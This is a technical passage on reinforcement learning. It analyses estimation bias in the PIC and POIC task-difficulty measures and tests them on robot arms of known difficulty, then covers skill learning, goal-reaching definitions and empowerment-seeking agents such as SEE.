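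The results for network architecture were mixed. Furuta and colleagues used PPO to train seven architectures on eight tasks, with four ways of drawing the initial weights. For each combination of task and weight distribution, they correlated PIC and POIC with the score across the architectures, which gave 64 correlations. Ten were significantly positive and five significantly negative, where chance would produce about three significant results in total. In Walker2d, the correlation for PIC was 0.78 when the weights came from a standard normal distribution but −0.79 with Xavier normal weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer. Someone choosing an architecture for a new task would therefore not know whether to prefer a high or a low PIC.

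### A thousand episodes in 100,000 bins

The PIC values themselves also have a problem, which follows from the number of bins. The estimate is the entropy of all the returns minus the average entropy of the returns of a single policy. With 1,000 episodes, a policy can fill at most 1,000 bins. Its estimated entropy is highest if every episode has its own bin:

−1,000 × (1/1,000) × ln(1/1,000) = ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats

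The estimate for M episodes cannot exceed ln M, however unpredictable the policy is. Furuta and colleagues report an average of 6.81 nats for Pendulum, just below this limit. For the average to be that high, at least 86% of the episodes must have landed in a bin that no other episode of the same policy reached.

The entropy of all the returns has a much higher ceiling, because 56 million episodes can fill all 100,000 bins. Suppose the parameters have no influence and the returns spread evenly over the bins. The true PIC is zero, since each policy's returns have the same entropy as all the returns together, ln 100,000 or 11.51 nats. The estimate for a single policy, however, is about 6.90 nats, slightly below the ceiling because a few episodes share a bin by chance. The estimated PIC is therefore 4.61 nats. For B bins and M episodes per policy, with M much smaller than B, this false value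 is close to

ln B − ln M = ln(B/M)

In a smaller case that can be worked out exactly, every policy runs for two episodes and collects 10, 20, 30 or 40 points in each, with equal probability. The entropy of all the returns is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. A policy's two returns match with probability 1/4, giving an estimated entropy of zero, and differ with probability 3/4, giving ln 2. The average is 0.520 nats, so the estimated PIC is 0.866 nats, even though the policies are identical and the true PIC is zero. With 100 episodes per policy, the estimate falls to about 0.015 nats.

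The same reasoning sets a lower limit on the estimated PIC for each benchmark task. The average entropy per policy cannot exceed 6.91 nats, so the estimate must be at least the entropy of all the returns minus 6.91 nats. The third column below is calculated from the published entropies.

| Task | Entropy of all returns | Lowest possible PIC estimate | Reported PIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10.52 | 3.61 | 3.71 |
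| MountainCar (continuous) | 10.10 | 3.19 | 5.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.76 | 1.86 | 2.49 |
| Cheetah run | 8.74 | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| Ant | 8.01 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Humanoid | 7.36 | 0.45 | 2.79 |
| Hopper | 7.09 | 0.18 | 3.57 |

For Pendulum, at least 3.61 of the 3.71 nats would have appeared even if all the networks had behaved identically. The networks probably did differ, but the reported PIC is almost no evidence that they did. Hopper's value is less suspect because its limit is low and the average entropy per policy, 3.52 nats, is far below the ceiling.

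Furuta and colleagues write that using many policies, episodes and bins reduces the error of the estimate, and they chose 100,000 bins to make sure they maximised PIC. More bins help only if there are enough episodes to fill them. If the bins were so fine that no two episodes shared one, the estimate would be ln 56,000, or 10.93 nats, for any task, because no two policies would appear to produce the same return.

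This error may have contributed to PIC's negative correlation with the score. In five of the thirteen tasks, the agent collects or loses whole points, so the return can take at most about a thousand values and the other bins stay empty. These tasks have PICs of 1.23 nats or less and an average score of 0.73. The other eight tasks have finely graded returns, with PICs from 1.77 to 5.95 nats and an average score of 0.58. Fine bins therefore inflate PIC mainly in tasks where the algorithms did worse. Calculating how much this changed the correlation would require the individual returns.

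### Correcting the estimate

Entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average. For example, a fair coin tossed twice lands on the same side both times in half of all cases, and its estimated entropy is then zero. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) includes the standard proof. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the frequencies lower the estimate on average.

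Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, proved that for n samples and m bins the average error lies between −ln(1 + (m−1)/n) and zero. For 1,000 episodes and 100,000 bins the lower bound is −4.62 nats, so the example with evenly spread returns is nearly the worst case. When the samples far outnumber the bins, the average error is close to −(m−1)/(2n). In 1955, George Miller proposed adding (m−1)/(2n) to the estimate, which is now called the Miller–Madow correction.

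For mutual information, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the matching formula. If one variable has r values, the other has s values, and there are n samples in total, the estimate is too high by about

(r−1)(s−1)/(2n)

With policies as one variable and bins as the other, this is approximately (B−1)/(2M). With two possible returns and 1,000 episodes per policy, the formula gives 0.0005 nats, so the estimates for the five-state process needed almost no correction. With 100,000 bins it gives 50 nats, far more than the largest PIC possible with that many bins. The formula doesn't work here because it assumes plentiful data.

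Applying the Miller–Madow correction only to the bins that contain episodes avoids such absurd results, but Paninski shows that with very few samples per bin, it removes only about half a nat of the bias. The jackknife, also common, recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and removes about one nat. In the example with a false PIC of 4.61 nats, roughly 4.1 nats would remain after the first correction and 3.6 after the second. Paninski also warns that the estimates can have a large bias but vary little from sample to sample, so confidence intervals can be narrow around a wrong value.

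*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections on data from neural networks. When samples were plentiful relative to the observed categories, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. When samples were scarce, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced negative estimates of mutual information, which cannot be negative. Other corrections also failed, but their results looked plausible and gave no sign of the error.

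Using fewer bins is safer. With 50 bins and 1,000 episodes per policy, the error in PIC is at most about 0.025 nats. Merging bins can hide real differences between returns but cannot create information, so the result is at worst a slightly inflated lower bound on the true PIC. Another check is to randomly reassign the recorded returns to policies and recalculate PIC. This removes any influence of the parameters, so any PIC that remains must come from the estimation. There are also better estimators. In *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, Paninski proved that one exists whose error vanishes as the data grow, even if there are always somewhat fewer samples than bins.

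### The smaller bias of POIC

POIC has only two outcomes, so it needs no bins, but each policy's probability of an optimal episode still has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes. Errors in this probability lower the estimated entropy per policy, as with the coin, and therefore raise the estimated POIC. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased and that the bias disappears as the data grow.

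Suppose every policy has the same 50% chance of an optimal episode, and the returns of all other episodes are too low to count. The true POIC is then zero. With two episodes per policy, the estimated probability is 0 or 1 for half of the policies, and the estimated POIC is 0.347 nats. With 1,000 episodes, the error is about 0.0005 nats. The error is smaller if the returns vary gradually, because each episode then contributes a probability between 0 and 1.

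An error of 0.0005 nats is negligible for CartPole, whose POIC is 0.153. But six of the thirteen tasks have a reported POIC below 0.0005: MountainCar, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and cheetah run. Their order could partly reflect this bias. The correlation of 0.807 hardly depends on their order, since all six values are practically zero compared with CartPole's.

Furuta and colleagues choose the temperature that maximises POIC on the same episodes they use to estimate it, which biases the estimate further upward. Choosing the temperature on one half of the episodes and estimating POIC on the other, as for the capacity, would remove this added bias. Nkhumise and colleagues point out that errors in either measure are hard to notice in most benchmarks, because the tasks differ in so many ways that their correct order is unknown.

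## Robot arms of known difficulty: where the estimates rank tasks wrongly

Nkhumise and colleagues made such errors visible by building a small family of tasks whose order of difficulty they knew in advance. In each task, a simulated robot arm moves in a horizontal plane, where gravity has no effect, and has to bring its tip to a target. The tip's starting position and the target are random in every episode, which lasts up to 50 steps. The first arm is a single link of 1.0 metre, and the second is a single link of 1.65 metres. The third has the same total length as the second, but a joint divides it into links of 0.95 and 0.70 metres.

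Each arm has two reward functions. The dense reward subtracts the squared distance to the target and the squared size of the action at every step, so every movement towards the target helps. The sparse reward is 0 when the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise, so stopping 6 centimetres away gets no more reward than never moving.

### The expected order

A second joint makes an arm harder to control because each joint's motion disturbs the other and the two have to work together. Small errors in the joint angles also add up. In a one-link arm, an error of ε radians moves the tip by ε times the arm's length. In a two-link arm, an error in the first joint swings the whole arm and an error in the second swings the outer link again, so the worst case is ε(l₁ + 2l₂), where l₁ and l₂ are the lengths of the inner and outer links. The worst-case errors for the three arms are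 1.0ε, 1.65ε and 2.35ε. Nkhumise and colleagues matched the total lengths so that only the number of joints would differ, but by their own formula the two-link arm's worst-case error is 42% larger than that of the one-link arm of the same length. The expected order of difficulty stays the same because the extra joint and the larger error both make the two-link arm harder to control.

They confirmed the order by training soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, five times on each task. SAC learned the short single-link task fastest and the two-link task slowest under both rewards, and it learned faster with dense rewards than with sparse ones. With the sparse reward, it solved the two-link task only when combined with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the arm reached as the target.

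Nkhumise and colleagues also tested the two-link arm with the dense reward and an obstacle with a radius of 2 centimetres in its workspace. A collision deducted 1,000 points and ended the episode. SAC took longer to learn this task than the version without the obstacle.

### The estimates

For each task, the team drew 10,000 networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, from a standard normal prior and ran each for 500 episodes without training. They calculated PIC and POIC as Furuta and colleagues had, with 100,000 bins for PIC. Higher values should mean easier tasks.

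| Arm | PIC, dense (nats) | PIC, sparse (nats) | POIC, dense (nats) | POIC, sparse (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1.0 m | 4.005 | 0.0851 | 0.002628 | 0.001958 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.0712 | 0.004105 | 0.001197 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.0460 | 0.000725 | 0.000946 |
| Two links with obstacle | 3.671 | not tested | 0.0213 | not tested |

With dense rewards, PIC ranks the three arms in reverse order of difficulty, making the two-link arm look easiest. POIC correctly ranks that arm as hardest but wrongly ranks the long single-link arm as easier than the short one. For the two-link arm, POIC is higher with the sparse reward than with the dense one, although SAC alone could not solve the sparse version. Adding the obstacle raises POIC almost thirtyfold, to the highest value of any task.

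Both measures rank the three arms correctly with sparse rewards. The table allows ten comparisons with a known answer: six between arms (three under each reward), three between the two rewards for the same arm, and one between the two-link arm with and without the obstacle. PIC and POIC each get seven right, where guessing would get five on average. Three of PIC's successes were almost guaranteed because the sparse return is a whole number from −50 to 0, and with only 51 possible values its PIC cannot exceed ln 51, or 3.93 nats.

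### Estimation error in the table

With 500 episodes per policy, the estimated entropy of one policy's returns cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.21 nats. Returns spread evenly over 100,000 bins would therefore give a PIC of about 5.3 nats even if the weights had no influence. All four dense PICs are below 5.3 nats, so the differences between them may reflect only how evenly the returns fill the bins.

The smallest POIC values are also doubtful. For a yes-or-no outcome with 500 episodes per policy, the formula in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* gives an upward error of up to about 0.001 nats. Both values for the two-link arm without an obstacle are below that. The error is probably smaller with dense rewards than with sparse ones, which alone would make the sparse task look easier. The gap of 0.0002 nats between the two rewards is therefore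 weak evidence of a wrong ranking. The error is far too small to explain the obstacle's 0.0213 nats.

The correct sparse rankings are uncertain for the same reason. With 51 possible returns, the formula gives an error of up to about 0.05 nats in PIC, and the two-link arm's entire PIC is 0.046 nats. Nkhumise and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and found highly significant differences between tasks, but resampling cannot remove an error that comes from having too few episodes per policy. Randomly reassigning the returns to policies would have shown how much of each value was spurious.

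Furuta and colleagues compared sixteen reward functions for Reacher, a two-joint arm, and their results are better evidence that POIC can favour a sparse reward. One sparse reward, with a target zone of 0.1, had a POIC of 0.0103 nats, against about 0.0058 for the straight-line distance penalties. Yet PPO reached a normalised score of only 0.376 with the sparse reward, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 with the distance penalties. These scores are not strictly comparable, because each reward function has its own scale, and an arm that stops just outside the target zone forfeits the whole sparse reward but loses very little under a distance penalty.

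### Control over the return and ease of learning

Even if every value in the table were exact, PIC could measure control over the return correctly without predicting how easy a task is to learn. How quickly an algorithm finds parameters with a high return also depends on how those parameters are arranged.

A hypothetical machine has a dial with 1,000 equally likely settings, each of which always gives a different return. Its PIC is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. If the returns rise steadily to a single best setting and fall steadily beyond it, a learner can find that setting in fewer than twenty tries by comparing settings and discarding the part of the dial that cannot contain the best one. If someone shuffles the returns among the settings, the learner needs about 500 tries on average. PIC and POIC are the same in both cases, because neither depends on which settings are next to each other. Most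 learning algorithms rely on that arrangement, since they improve a policy through small changes.

Control and difficulty increase together in the arms. The tip of a single link moves on a circle, while the two-link arm can reach any point in a ring between 0.25 and 1.65 metres from its base, assuming that its joints turn freely. If we count positions about 10 centimetres apart as distinct, the short link, the long link and the two-link arm can reach roughly 63, 104 and 840 of them. If the arms have enough time to reach any of these positions, their empowerment over the tip's position is 6.0, 6.7 and 9.7 bits, which ranks them in the same order as the dense PICs. But having more reachable positions also makes a given target harder to find. For targets spread evenly over the reachable positions, the chance that a random position is within 5 centimetres of the target is 1.6%, 1.0% and less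 than 0.1% respectively. Nkhumise and colleagues also note that additional joints allow more agile and precise movement, but leave the algorithm with more target positions to learn.

This defence only partly succeeds, because PIC measures control over the return, not over the arm's tip. The second joint increases that control only if the sampled networks differ consistently in how well they use it to approach the target. The plots show no sign of this. After rescaling, the average returns of the two-link policies were closer together than those of the single-link policies, although the two-link returns also varied less from episode to episode. Accepting the defence also means giving up the original purpose of PIC and POIC, which was to measure difficulty.

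The distinction explains the obstacle result better. After rescaling, the returns in that task fell into two bands, below 0.4 when the arm hit the obstacle and above 0.6 when it did not. Whether a network tends to swing the arm into a fixed obstacle depends on its weights. POIC uses the temperature that maximises the information, and this temperature probably made "optimal" mean little more than "no collision". A high POIC then correctly indicates that the networks differ in how often they collide, but not whether any of them can reach the target.

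### Rare solutions, a fixed prior and exploration

Nkhumise and colleagues offer several explanations. The first is that good policies are rare under the prior. No sampled policy had an average return near the maximum, although some reached it in single episodes, probably because the tip happened to start close to the target. Differences between bad policies may be a poor guide to how hard it is to find a good one. The lucky episodes also distort POIC with dense rewards, because they help set the return that counts as fully optimal. Even a perfect policy would fall short of this return whenever the target was far away.

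The rarity of good policies can make the estimates uninformative, but it doesn't explain why PIC reverses the order. A different prior might have helped, so the team tried adding bias terms, doubling the variance of the weights, using larger layers and drawing the weights from a uniform distribution. The distribution of returns hardly changed on the task they plotted, the long single link with dense rewards. But all of these priors consist of untrained networks, so the test is weak evidence about priors that contain more good policies.

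Besides criticizing the fixed prior, Nkhumise and colleagues point out that neither measure accounts for how hard it is to explore the environment's states. The sparse two-link task supports this criticism. Hindsight experience replay made it solvable without changing the arm, the target or the reward. PIC and POIC depend only on untrained networks, so their values for the task are the same with and without this technique and cannot predict both results.

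Conserva and colleagues divide difficulty into visitation complexity (reaching the relevant states), estimation complexity (learning enough from what the agent has seen) and representation complexity (finding a useful internal description of the observations). Existing measures for small environments quantify the first two but require too much computation for most environments of practical interest, and the third still lacks a suitable measure. Conserva and colleagues suggest giving up some generality and designing measures for particular kinds of environment. The robot arms are a natural place to test such measures because a wrong ranking is easy to recognise.

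### Three proposed repairs

Nkhumise and colleagues propose three ways to improve the measures. One is to measure difficulty by the mean and variance of the distances between random policies and an optimal policy. This builds on *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024), which describes each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The distance between two policies is the least effort needed to turn one pattern of visits into the other, as if moving piles of earth.

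The 2024 paper measures the effort of learning as the length of the path an algorithm takes through such patterns, divided by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. A ratio of 1 means the algorithm went straight to the solution. On a five-by-five grid, the average ratio for DQN rose from 12.4 with dense rewards to 137 with sparse ones, and for SAC from 9.3 to 27.8. The ratio reflects the difference between dense and sparse rewards, but it depends heavily on the algorithm and assumes that training ends with an optimal policy.

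The proposed fix uses only the direct distance. This requires already knowing an optimal policy, which is rarely the case for a new task. Another problem is that the pattern of visits depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics, not on the reward. If the same policy is optimal under a dense and a sparse reward, the distances are identical and the two tasks would get the same difficulty rating, even though training on the arms and the grid showed a clear difference between dense and sparse rewards.

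Another proposal keeps PIC and POIC but repeats the calculation during training. After every k updates, one adds random noise to the current weights and runs the resulting policies. The estimates are then averaged over the training run. The result depends on how the learning algorithm explores. The proposal also loses the main practical advantage of the original measures, which is that they need no training. A single calculation with 10,000 policies and 500 episodes per policy takes 5 million episodes.

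When Furuta and colleagues tracked the measures during training on the benchmark tasks, they used only 100 policies and 100 episodes per policy at each stage. On HalfCheetah, a small network settled on a poor solution and its POIC stayed high, while a larger network kept improving and its POIC fell. Averaging POIC over training could therefore make the unsuccessful run look like the easier task. The noise added to the weights would also need careful tuning. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, ten times the value in the 2021 experiment, and noise that large could destroy what the network has learned.

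The remaining proposal is to replace the standard network with one that has useful behaviour built in. For a robot, this could be a set of skills or a set of movement primitives, which are adjustable templates for whole movements. Randomly chosen parameters would then produce purposeful movements more often, and the sample would cover more of what the arm can do. However, the measure would also depend on which behaviours the designer builds in. If the templates already include reaching for a point, the two-link task will look easy mainly because of the templates.

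## Learned skills: choosing among behaviours instead of network weights

A designer would have to supply the movement templates that Nkhumise and colleagues suggest, but a program can learn its own repertoire of behaviours, or skills. It trains one policy π(a|s,z), which receives the current state s and a code z. The code can be a whole number from 1 to 4 or a short list of numbers. The program draws the code at random when a skill starts and keeps it fixed while the skill runs, so each code selects one behaviour. Unlike the action sequences in the maze, these behaviours are closed-loop, so a robot walking to a corner can correct its course after a push.

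After training, the thousands of network weights are fixed, and the code z replaces θ as the parameter that varies. The mutual information between code and outcome, under a stated prior, therefore meets the earlier definition of controllability. It is easier to estimate than PIC because a few codes can cover the whole repertoire, and most codes of a well-trained policy produce purposeful behaviour, which random weights rarely do. But the result now depends on training, so a low value may mean that the agent has little control or that it hasn't yet learned to use the control it has.

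### Recognising a skill from its outcome

Suppose a robot in a square room has four skills, and an observer sees only its final position S. The observer can identify the skill from S if each one leads to a different corner, but learns nothing about it if all four lead to the same corner. Skill-learning methods train a second network, a classifier, to predict the skill from the outcome, and reward the policy when the prediction is good.

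The quality of these guesses also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

We know H(Z), because we chose the prior. We don't know p(z|s), the true probability that code z led to outcome s, but the classifier provides an approximation, q(z|s). The average error that this approximation introduces is

E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[log (p(z|s) / q(z|s))]

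The right-hand side is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Replacing p with q can therefore only lower the result:

I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

The two sides are equal if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

For four equally likely skills, H(Z) is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Suppose the classifier always gives its first guess a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three skills. If the first guess is right 90% of the time, the bound is

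1.386 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln(0.1/3) = 1.386 − 0.435 = 0.951 nats

A classifier with equally good first guesses but the wrong confidence gives a lower bound:

| Probability given to the first guess | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 nats |
| 90% | 0.95 nats |
| 99% | 0.81 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.58 nats |

The true information can also be higher than 0.95 nats at the same success rate. If the final position identifies the skill in 80% of episodes and narrows it down to two equally likely skills in the rest, the best guess is still right 90% of the time, but the information is 1.25 nats.

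Imperfect classifiers therefore make the estimate too low, whereas too few episodes per policy made PIC too high. The claim about classifiers holds only if we test them on new episodes. They may have memorised the answers for their training episodes, and the estimate can then exceed the true value.

A skill-learning program turns the bound into a reward by giving the policy log q(z|s) − log p(z) for an episode with code z and outcome s. In the example, this reward is 1.28 when the classifier's first guess is right and −2.01 when it is wrong, and its average is 0.951. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then raise the average without a reward from the environment.

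*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) derives the same bound for single actions instead of skills. The tutorial also explains why guessing which action caused an outcome is usually easier than predicting the outcome. In a grid world, only one action leads from a given cell to a given neighbour, but an agent in the central cell may move to any of four cells.

In 2016, Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra used the bound to learn skills in a method called variational intrinsic control. Their classifier identified each skill from the state in which it ended. A 2019 method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") applied the classifier to every state along the way, so it can distinguish two skills that reach the same corner by different routes, which the 2016 method cannot.

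### What a state allows and what the skills achieve

The bound describes the skills an agent has learned so far. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguishes this actual flow of information from empowerment, which is a "potential quantity".

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues apply the distinction between effective and potential empowerment to skills. Each skill starts in state s₀, the episode stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the outcome S₊ is the agent's state when it stops. At γ = 0.99, an episode typically lasts about 100 steps. The effective empowerment of a policy π from s₀ is I(Z;S₊) with a uniform prior over the codes. The potential empowerment of s₀ is the maximum effective empowerment over all policies.

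Suppose a robot can move in one step from a hall to any of four rooms, where it then stays. With one skill for each room, the information is γ ln 4 rather than ln 4, because the episode may stop before the robot leaves the hall. At γ = 0.95, the hall's potential empowerment is therefore 1.32 nats. If training has produced skills for only two of the rooms, with two codes for each, the effective empowerment is 0.66 nats, while the potential empowerment is still 1.32 nats.

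Ji and colleagues also express effective empowerment as time saved. A robot that draws a new skill for every attempt needs, on average, four times as many attempts to end up in a particular room as one that keeps using the right skill. The information is the average logarithm of this ratio. Episodes that stop in the hall have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the average, so it comes to γ ln 4.

In one grid experiment, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and can enter some areas only with the key. A policy that seeks high potential empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room, where the largest number of distinguishable skills is available. In another experiment, a wall with a small opening divides the grid, and at γ = 0.95 empowerment is highest in the cells at the opening.

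Capacity is normally a maximum over input distributions, but these definitions keep the distribution of codes uniform. Ji and colleagues prove that this loses no generality if the code is continuous and the policy is free to change, because the policy can assign a larger share of the codes to behaviours that should occur more often. On the slippery floor described earlier, where a step succeeds half the time, an agent reaches the capacity of 0.322 bits by staying with probability 0.6 and stepping with probability 0.4. If z is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, a policy that stays when z is below 0.6 and steps otherwise produces these probabilities.

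With only two equally likely codes, the agent does best by using one for each action, which gives 0.311 bits. Ji and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that a uniform prior over a finite set of skills can fall short of capacity. Five codes would be enough to reach it here, with three for staying and two for stepping. Gregor and colleagues considered learning the prior as well, but found it difficult to optimise together with the policy, and in practice used a uniform prior over a finite set, as did DIAYN. Newer methods have switched to continuous codes.

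The argument applies only while the policy can still change. Once training has fixed which code produces which behaviour, changing the prior over the codes may change the result, just as it may with a prior over network weights.

### Three meanings of reaching a goal

The classifier rewards skills that an observer can tell apart, but people usually want an agent that reaches goals on command. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, explain why training for one can help with the other. They begin by showing that researchers use three different definitions of reaching a goal:

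- With a persistent goal, the agent collects a reward on every visit, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ.
- With exact timing, only the agent's state after exactly K steps counts.
- With an opportunity window, the agent has to reach the goal at least once within K steps, and an earlier arrival can count for more.

These definitions can require different policies. In an example by Modirshanechi and colleagues, a traveller has to cross a river, either by a risky jump or by a safe but slow bridge. Suppose that a jump from the starting point succeeds 8% of the time and a jump from a place one step away succeeds 10% of the time. Crossing by the bridge takes three steps in all. A failed jump ends the journey, and a traveller who reaches the goal stays there. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expected rewards are:

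| | Jump at once | Walk one step, then jump | Take the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Exact timing | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Opportunity window | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |

Each definition has a different best plan, and many algorithms implicitly assume one definition. The simplest form of hindsight experience replay, for instance, relabels each episode with its final state, which suits a definition based on exact timing.

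The conflict disappears under some conditions. In a deterministic environment, the shortest path is optimal for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If the agent can wait at the goal and gets no bonus for speed, a single policy is optimal for both exact timing and the window.

All three definitions reward an agent whose behaviour depends on the command. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure this dependence as goal sensitivity, which is how much better the agent does at a goal when someone commands that goal than when someone commands a random one. With J(g|g′) for the expected reward for reaching goal g when the command is g′, and N possible goals,

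C = average of J(g|g) over all g − average of J(g|g′) over all g and g′

The assumptions are that every state can be a goal and that all goals are equally likely. For exact timing, the second average is always 1/N, because the agent is in exactly one state after K steps whatever the command was. The same is true of a persistent goal, where the expected reward equals the probability of being at the goal at a random stopping time. In both cases, performance equals goal sensitivity, C, plus 1/N, so maximising either maximises the other. An agent that reaches each of four goals 90% of the time has a goal sensitivity of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65.

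An opportunity window is different because the agent can pass through several states before time runs out. The best route to one goal may lead through another, which lowers C because the agent was not commanded to reach that second goal. Maximising goal sensitivity can therefore produce a suboptimal policy. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only that performance is at least C × N/(N − 1).

In a deterministic environment, the original measure of K-step empowerment equals log(1 + N C*), where C* is the highest goal sensitivity possible under exact timing. From the best cell in the ten-by-ten maze, an agent can reach 46 of the 100 cells in five steps. It can reach a random goal on time with probability 0.46, so C* is 0.45. The formula gives log₂ 46, or 5.52 bits, as before.

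### Matching the skills to the goals

The remaining step is from goals to skills. If G is the commanded goal and S′ the outcome, the information I(G;S′) has a lower limit that rises with goal sensitivity. For persistent goals and exact timing, it also has an upper limit, provided that the agent never does better at a goal when someone commands a different one. With four goals and a success rate of 90%, the limits are 0.95 and 1.25 nats, the same values as for the four recognised skills. High information therefore implies good performance, but only if S′ is the outcome that matches the definition of reaching a goal:

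| Definition | Matching outcome for skill learning |
|---|---|
| Persistent goal | The state at a random stopping time |
| Exact timing | The state after K steps |
| Opportunity window | For every state, the discounted reward for its first visit |

The result for the opportunity window is weaker. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the information is at least 2C² nats but give no general upper limit, so high information doesn't guarantee good performance. They leave open which training objective is best in this case. The closest existing objective uses the agent's whole trajectory, much of which is irrelevant to the goals.

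Skills learned with the wrong choice of outcome can be useless. Suppose four skills take a robot to the same corner by four different routes. A classifier given the whole trajectory identifies the skill perfectly, so the information is the full ln 4 nats (2 bits). But under exact timing the goal sensitivity is zero, because the robot ends in the same place whichever skill it uses.

Using learned skills to reach goals also requires deciding which skill serves which goal. If every skill serves the same number of goals, the information about the goal equals the information about the skill. But if nearly all goals use the same skill, the diversity of the others adds little. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest checking how evenly an agent uses its skills, since training more skills may not help.

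These results are proved only for environments with finitely many states, and Modirshanechi and colleagues note that extending them to continuous spaces may require stronger assumptions. The proofs also don't cover goals that specify only part of the state, such as a robot's position but not its speed. For such goals, the researchers suggest giving the classifier only the relevant part of the state.

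### Training an agent to seek empowered states

Most skill-learning methods start every skill from the same state or close to it, so the agent never learns where to go to have more options. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, add a policy that looks for states with high potential empowerment. Their method, called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together:

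1. The potential policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. From the state it has reached, the skill policy takes over with a random code for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to pick out the code from many alternatives, given an earlier and a later state.
4. The skill policy receives the classifier's score as its reward.
5. The average expected score over eight random codes estimates the empowerment of each state. This estimate is the reward for the potential policy.

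Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between the classifier and the skill policy never lowers the information if the classifier is perfect and each policy update is an exact improvement. They acknowledge that neither condition holds for neural networks in practice.

The form of the classifier turned out to be important. A network φ assigns every state a point on a learned map, and the code z is a direction on that map. The classifier's score for a code is proportional to

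z · (φ(later state) − φ(earlier state))

so a skill earns more by moving the agent further in its own direction. When the team replaced this formula with a more flexible network, training became less stable. In a task where a four-legged robot kicks a ball, the ball reached 280 of 576 floor tiles during training instead of 539. In a related task without a focus on the ball, the flexible network reported higher empowerment than the original formula even though the robot behaved worse. It had learned to recognise skills from tiny differences in the state. To limit this, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states that the classifier sees in the continuous tasks, so that only larger differences count.

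They also choose which part of the state counts as the outcome. The policies still observe everything.

| Task | Outcome | Potential policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 state variables | Walks to the centre and stays there | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer: the same robot and arena | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
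| BuilderBench: a gripper and three blocks | Positions of the blocks | Moves behind the blocks | Knock the blocks in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic: a survival game | 12 items in the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and craft |

The difference between the first two rows comes largely from the choice of outcome. The robot's body and the arena are the same in both, but the robot seeks the ball only when the outcome is the ball's position, as with the pushable box in the 2005 experiment.

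Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that estimate open-loop empowerment. Variational information maximisation (VIM, 2015) predicts the action sequence from its result, and LatentGCE (2021) learns a linear model with Gaussian noise, for which the capacity has a formula. In Ant, agents trained with either method barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither method's agent reliably approached the ball, and LatentGCE's sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the agent can do less with it. The comparison is not entirely even, because the team had to write much of the code for both methods themselves and limited VIM to action sequences of 30 steps, since longer ones made it unstable. In two simple tests, a pendulum and a ball in a box, their version of LatentGCE did find the most empowered states.

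Switching from one policy to the other within an episode also mattered. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the potential policy no longer reached the centre in Ant or the blocks in BuilderBench. This is probably because the skills were then trained only near the starting state, so their scores were unreliable estimates of the empowerment of distant states.

The survival game is the largest of the four tasks, with 1,345 observed variables and 17 actions. The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without any reward from the game. The best earlier result for agents motivated by exploration alone was about 5.5. The agent also learned to dodge and kill enemies, which fits the definition of empowerment, because an agent loses all control over its outcomes when it dies. Early in training, it built shelters from plants and crafting tables.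 An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex items.

The comparison with 5.5 achievements is less clear than it looks, because Ji and colleagues describe both results as coming from a billion training steps but list two billion for SEE in their settings. The two billion also excludes simulation for the classifier, which adds 0.9 steps for every step counted. Using the inventory as the outcome also helps SEE, since many achievements consist of collecting or making items. The team excluded health and hunger because full control over health would include skills that reduce it.

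The number of achievements is also a poor measure of empowerment in this game. Ji and colleagues have to subtract a term that compares the code with 1,023 random alternatives for the classifier's score to give a lower bound on the information. This term discourages exploration, so they leave it out for the first 30% of training and then phase it in. The agent unlocked more than 9 achievements when they left the term out throughout training, but its scores were no longer estimates of empowerment. It unlocked far fewer when they included the term from the start.

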